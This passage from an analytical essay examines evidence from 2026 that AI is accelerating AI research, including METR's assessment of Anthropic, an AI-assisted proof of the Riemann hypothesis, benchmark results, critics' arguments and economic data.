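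The 19% figure is out of date. METR called it a snapshot of early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described new data that pointed to a material speedup. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that developers are probably faster with AI than they were a year earlier, but that selection effects make the new data very weak evidence of how much faster. For example, if developers hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI, the trial misses the tasks AI helps with most.

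The gap between people's impressions and the measured times is the more lasting result, and it's a good reason to distrust any company's staff survey, including Anthropic's. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) said the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because calibrated answers are known to be hard to get.

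Records of finished work don't depend on memory, but they need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that if a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding and other work count equally and only coding increases eightfold, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

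Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the code. When code is easy to produce, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. A reader who replied to Kwa said that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as it used to. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR's staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. But they saw much more than outsiders normally do.

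In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing used for training, headcount and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

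METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the testing document published with that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

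The confidence interval covers the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Lorica reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The 1.4 figure suggests that the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace. It doesn't refute the claim about Anthropic, since one company can speed up more than the others. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look faster by comparison.

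### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore bring Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace, and other causes add the remaining 0.18.

| Estimate | Total pace, compared with the old rate | Pace with only AI's share of the increase |
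|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The last column applies the same 80% share to every row only as an illustration. The share is very uncertain and could vary with the total.

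METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

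Elimination is a weaker method than a trial because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that works without AI. The public also can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and says researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

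METR is reasonably independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The result was also unexpected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

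Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall pace.

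AI can make part of a company's work 12 times faster while the company as a whole becomes only 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if AI sped up about 45% of the work on a new model by that much and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before.

METR found no major bottleneck in ideas, data, or computing for training and experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears on the dispute over experiments, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. The index also consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to verify, so broader abilities may be improving more slowly. But METR's estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.

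### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up its own development. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it if one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity isn't enough, because the company's gain can be much smaller when other parts of the work don't speed up (Amdahl's law) and computing power is short.

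In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the numbers in the private report.

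METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little in practice, because the uncertainty extends well below and well above 2. But readers of the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic thought it was.

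On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model probably hasn't met the threshold and doesn't seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model, while the statement to investors is about where the research is going.

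A sensible reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR's assessment the day it appeared. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A week later, the company was still promising further reports. An analysis that includes the measurements behind the 80% would be more useful than another estimate of the total.

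### What the companies measure

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A weakness of the index is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model may overstate what another model contributed.

Even if the 26% is exactly right, it is too small to explain METR's result. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), by Amdahl's law. So AI must also help a great deal with work that people lead. Employees likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and only to a small extent by working autonomously.

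Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the index forward and projects that Claude will lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Two data points six months apart can't support much extrapolation. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, and the last few per cent could take longer than everything before them. Automating those last few per cent is also especially valuable because, under Amdahl's law, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speed-up.

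OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. By October, its agents succeeded at 35% of real research tasks that take people four to eight hours, but in September more than half of the successes on such tasks had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, the agents completed fewer than one in five of these tasks without help.

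OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is a much larger step than an automated intern, which can save time by running experiments that someone else has chosen well. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running.

In a September essay, Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and public measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising at about the same rate as in the previous two years. His challenge is fair because a strong feedback loop should eventually appear in public data. The newer OpenAI figures weaken his reading, and METR's assessment suggests why an acceleration might be hard to see from outside. Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October, and the steeper trend depends partly on them. If Naam is wrong, publicly available models should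 start to rise well above the old trend in 2027.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

AI can double the speed at which a company works without causing an intelligence explosion. Similarly, better computers might make a company permanently more productive, but it wouldn't keep accelerating. An explosion requires each improved AI to speed up the next round of AI development by more than the growing difficulty of making improvements slows it down.

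*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this feedback as a product of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% better model raises research output by 0.6%, and 1% more research output makes the next model 0.5% better. The product is 0.3, so an initial improvement of 1% brings another 0.3%, then 0.09% and so on, for a total of about 1.4%. If the product were above 1, each addition would be larger than the one before.

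Their rough calculation in September suggested that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They published it before METR's assessment, but METR's figure doesn't contradict it, because the pace could double whether the product is above or below 1. Their analysis also allows for what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle, in which AI gets better at AI research benchmarks but not at most other valuable work.

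*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition by analogy with epidemics. Much like λ/β, its "recursive reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. A company could pass that point before anyone notices an acceleration, or accelerate sharply without passing it.

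The next measurements will matter more than the 1.9. If Anthropic's pace settled near that level, that would suggest a large but limited gain in productivity. If it rose to 2.5 and then 3.5 without a matching increase in chips or staff, that would be strong evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. METR has good data on only one change of pace so far, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Even a limited gain in speed would add years' worth of progress by the end of 2030. At 1.9 times the old rate, the period from October 2025 to the end of 2030 would bring about as much progress as ten years did before. At 1.4 times, it would bring a little over seven years' worth. Whether either would be enough for superintelligence depends on how far the gains spread beyond tasks that are easy to check.

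People who run AI companies and people who warn about them agree more closely that AI can speed up its own development than they do on most other premises. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI development. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The range of signatories shows that the concern extends beyond the fringe, but the date depends on the same kind of trend lines as other forecasts.

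Developers can also slow the loop on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The commentary objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and that nobody outside the company can verify the delay.

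Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That would slow the loop much more than a two-week wait would, since Anthropic's three internal models came only a month or two apart.

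## Whether skill at checkable tasks extends to all cognitive work

METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic comes mostly from tasks that a program can grade. The third premise of the argument for superintelligence by 2030 is that the gains also extend to the rest of cognitive work, where an expert may need days to judge an answer, or nobody may know for years whether it was right.

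### Why progress follows the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A program that checks a mathematical answer in one second can grade 86,400 attempts a day. A lawyer who needs half an hour to judge a draft contract can grade 16 in an eight-hour day, and a second lawyer might disagree with several of those grades. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice and much more consistent feedback in mathematics than in law.

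A reliable check also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. If a program can recognise correct proofs, the model can try 500 times, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Most graders are less reliable than such a program. The table assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers that the grader accepts | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
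|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

If a grader accepts a fifth of wrong answers, making more attempts mostly produces more wrong answers that pass. Training with a weak grader makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce the kind of wrong answer the grader accepts.

All this predicts very uneven ability. People's skills tend to go together, so someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always plan a holiday, but the same needn't be true of an AI. Researchers call the uneven boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. GPT-4 helped the consultants on tasks that suited it. On a business problem chosen to be beyond the model, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but users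 probably still find it hard to tell which tasks are beyond a model.

Some of the skill gained on checkable tasks should extend to other work, because trying an approach, noticing a contradiction and starting again are useful in law as well as in mathematics. Developers also have experts write rubrics, which a model then uses to mark answers. This works as far as the rubric captures what matters. A model can easily use a rubric to check whether a business plan includes a cash-flow forecast, but not whether the business will attract customers.

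AI research could also produce training methods that need much less feedback. People learn to practise law from far fewer graded attempts than a model gets in mathematics, so such methods must be possible in some form, but nobody knows how hard they are to find.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant, in 372 groups of related papers. These figures therefore don't give the model's success rate. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, and a proof of the Unique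 Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers are only 0.4% of the total, but that figure includes only the fatal errors OpenAI found in a day.

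Verification varies widely across the collection. Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings. It is safest to judge each result separately and to consider those with checked Lean proofs much better established than the rest.

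It is also hard to tell how much people contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish its prompts and outsiders can't see how much guidance they contained. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company released in August, gives more detail about an earlier batch. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model.

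Other results cost far more. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The company reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems, according to Mint's *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years*.

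Some mathematicians dislike this way of publishing. The Association for Human Mathematics called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, partly because human verification begins only after hundreds of machine-written papers have appeared. That is a fair complaint about who has to do the checking. It also shows how quickly checking becomes the bottleneck once plausible proofs are easy to find.

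### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is large enough. Mathematicians can extend the function to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2.

The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

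AI had already produced partial results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but the company didn't expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. OpenAI claimed in one of its October manuscripts that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which is a much weaker statement than Riemann's.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with an internal version of Claude. A small part of Lean called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that no step is missing. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, this software is very different from a language model because it is completely literal and doesn't guess.

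A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers the ways such a proof could go wrong.

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and not something that merely looks like it.
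- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof, which was an inert file that no malicious code in the original could influence. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory is sound.

Later checks also support the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports favourable results from Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT. By 1 December nobody had documented a fundamental error, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on the Czech site Root.cz. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*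 (2026). The institute's indecision is hardly a reason to doubt the proof, and it seems right to regard the hypothesis as proved.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge first claimed more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, or 0.4% of the original.

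Rubinstein has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a very high power but can't be very large. In a simple version, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

His fuller account is 265 pages long and still has gaps. Two other write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, relied heavily on AI, and people haven't independently reviewed either in full. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but leaves one necessary bound unproved. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

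This is roughly what one would expect if AI progress depends on whether results can be checked. Lean can check correctness and anyone can count lines, so AI produced a correct proof and then a much shorter one within a week. No program can check whether a reader understands why the hypothesis is true, and the work of explaining it is still unfinished.

### How much was Alpöge and how much was Claude

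Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for about six weeks. By his account, he saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's favourite example, which uses theta lifts. These carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X theta lifts, or 1,000 of them when X is a million.

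Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair, because Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and nobody has published a comparable attempt by Claude without such an expert guiding it. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the AI can do alone.

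The proof still contradicted a well-informed prediction. About five weeks earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said the problem needed something beyond current AI and had suggested 2050 for further progress. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician also has to come up with the possible steps.

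Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, a task that is extremely hard for people can still be unusually well suited to AI, in the way that long multiplication suited earlier computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a more careful claim. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything developers can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. That is a strong argument for the premise that AI will speed up its own development. It supports the third premise only indirectly, since AI would still have to find a way to learn work that nobody can test as well.

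### Results on work that is hard to grade

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few direct tests, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

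Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own. But the pattern fits METR's November update and Epoch AI's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks. Both models are newer than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested, so at the end of 2026 AI still had trouble with work that needs judgement.

Even where a program can grade the result, the choice of score matters. OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary computer work, such as copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet. In the original 2024 version, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Models have improved much since then. For its successor, OSWorld 2.0, the relevant score is full completion, which gives no credit for a partly finished task. One error can make the whole result useless, as when an agent books a flight for the wrong day. An agent that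 independently meets each of ten requirements with 90% probability will meet nine on average, but all ten only 35% of the time.

Laboratory work adds another difficulty, because someone has to carry out the instructions by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. Participants attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

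| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages for the whole workflow correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit on that measure. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

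The models of that time already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is a good reason not to infer practical usefulness from test scores. It is much weaker evidence about current models, and by October 2026 there was still no comparable trial with models from that year. The trial also measured how well beginners could use advice, and a model may be able to describe the right procedure but not detect that a novice is holding the pipette incorrectly.

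### ARC-AGI as a test of scepticism

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because he thought other tests rewarded memorised skills. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the system has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. They come with no instructions, so the system has to work out the goal by acting.

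| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, scaffold with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both GPT-6 Astra scores on the same day. It uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models, because every model gets the same standard scaffold. The other score came from a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of its work. The 37-point gap is therefore due to the change of scaffold on one model, rather than progress over time.

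GPT-6 Astra may have been able to solve nearly all the environments but lost track of earlier observations in the standard scaffold, in which case 62.7% understates its ability. Or OpenAI's engineers may have supplied part of the skill that the test was meant to measure. Testing the same features, unchanged, on very different long tasks would show which explanation is right. If the features help there too, they are a general kind of memory, and it makes sense to count them as part of the system.

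Either score refutes the prediction that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems of this kind. Six months earlier, the best model had scored half a per cent. Sceptics who predict that AI will fail a particular test have a poor record, and Tao's comment about the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous recent example.

But ARC-AGI can't settle the third premise, because a program grades the test. Developers can build similar environments and train models in them, which is much harder to do for running a hospital or raising a child. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

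### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy (2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world behaves, so that it can predict the effects of its actions before it acts. He also thinks text alone is a poor way to learn such a model.

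He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, and has learned from it to pour a drink and climb stairs. All the text used to train a large language model amounts to about as much data, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

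The calculation shows that text leaves a lot out, but bytes are a crude measure of what one can learn, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what she saw the second before. Developers also train current models on images and video, and reinforcement learning lets agents learn from the results of their actions. LeCun's position is strongest for physical skills, which most definitions of superintelligence exclude. Mathematics is a weak test of his position because a mathematician can work almost entirely with symbols.

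Even if LeCun is right about language models, he could be wrong to doubt superintelligence. He has founded a company to build an alternative to them, and AI could help find a better design if it takes over much of AI research.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations that differ from their training data and need to be combined with symbolic software that follows explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

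The Riemann proof can be read as supporting either side. A language model found the argument, which is more than many critics of neural networks thought possible. But people trust the result because Lean checked it, and Lean is the kind of symbolic system Marcus recommends. An unreliable source of ideas and a reliable checker make a reliable combination, as the first row of the table of graders shows. Where no such checker exists, as in medical diagnosis, Marcus's objection still mostly applies.

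### Normal technology and the limits of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as quickly as electricity did, because people and organisations have to learn to use it and because dangerous mistakes make them cautious. As an example of what goes wrong without that caution, they cite a program meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

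This argument is convincing for hospitals, but an AI company doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own model for research, and it can start the day the model is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay superintelligence by limiting revenue, but it doesn't prevent AI from becoming more capable inside AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people already perform some tasks nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They don't expect it to be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests, either.

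Such a ceiling can arise in weather forecasting because small errors in the initial measurements grow as the forecast looks further ahead. If the errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately adds only about 20 days of useful forecast, because errors grow about 1,000-fold in ten doublings. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements gains even less. Election forecasts may be limited in a similar way, because results can depend on events that nobody can foresee.

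Low ceilings on performance make it harder for an AI to outperform people by a wide margin at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if it is at least as capable as they are. Nobody, for example, can predict coin tosses much better than anyone else. If a large share of human work has similarly low ceilings, AI could transform science and still fall short of the strictest definitions of superintelligence. It is unclear how large that share is, and ceilings can be higher than they appear. People long thought the best chess players were close to perfect, but Stockfish plays far better than they do.

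### Knowledge that takes time

Some facts can't be deduced from what anyone already knows. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one in 1,000 patients. A trial of 300 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one such case, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 patients. An AI could suggest a safer drug or choose better patients for the trial. But unless existing data contain some sign of the problem, an AI can't find it until many people have taken the drug, however intelligent it is. If the damage takes five years to appear, the trial also has to last that long.

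The same applies to measuring how a new alloy weakens with age, whether a teaching method helps children in later life, or how a law changes people's behaviour. Running more copies of an AI doesn't make the alloy age faster, although heating the alloy can sometimes give an early indication of how it will weaken.

AI can still reduce the need for experiments. AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shapes of many proteins that would previously have taken months to determine in a laboratory. It can do this because Google DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Fields without such a collection will first have to build one, which will require robots and technicians as much as software.

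These delays affect the third premise in two ways. They limit what a superintelligence could achieve in its first years, but they don't stop AI from outperforming human scientists, who have to wait for the same experiments. More seriously, they limit training. A model that finds out only once every five years whether its medical strategy worked can't learn from millions of attempts, as it does in mathematics. It would have to learn from old records, simulations or knowledge of other fields, all of which may be misleading about a new treatment.

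### Capability and economic effect

Economic data from 2026 show a large gap between what AI can do and what companies gain from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In the US Census Bureau's survey of a broader sample of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, just under half of American firms would use it by the end of 2030.

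Software is the best place to look for a larger effect, since programmers adopted AI early and much of their work is checkable. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law a 30% increase in output would mean that coding had made up only about 36% of the work. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it with customers and persuading people to use it, all of which are harder to grade. The calculation is rough, since 180% was the highest figure and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But it plausibly explains how AI can be extremely good at one part of a job without changing the result much. Downloads stayed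 flat, which suggests that some of the extra software wasn't worth having.

Effects on jobs are also uneven. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Beginners often do well-defined tasks that a senior colleague can check quickly, the kind of work AI does best. Employers may also have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners.

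Low profits today are weak evidence that AI will stay limited. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. The motors worked well long before then, but owners first had to redesign their factories around them. The figures are better evidence against the common inference that a system with a brilliant test result can already do the whole job.

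## What forecasters expect, and how reliable their numbers are

To predict when superintelligence will arrive, forecasters have to judge three premises together: how long the trend continues, how much AI speeds up research and how far the gains spread. Most publish only the result, as a probability or a median year (the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened). Their forecasts range from a one-in-three chance within a year to a median of 2050.

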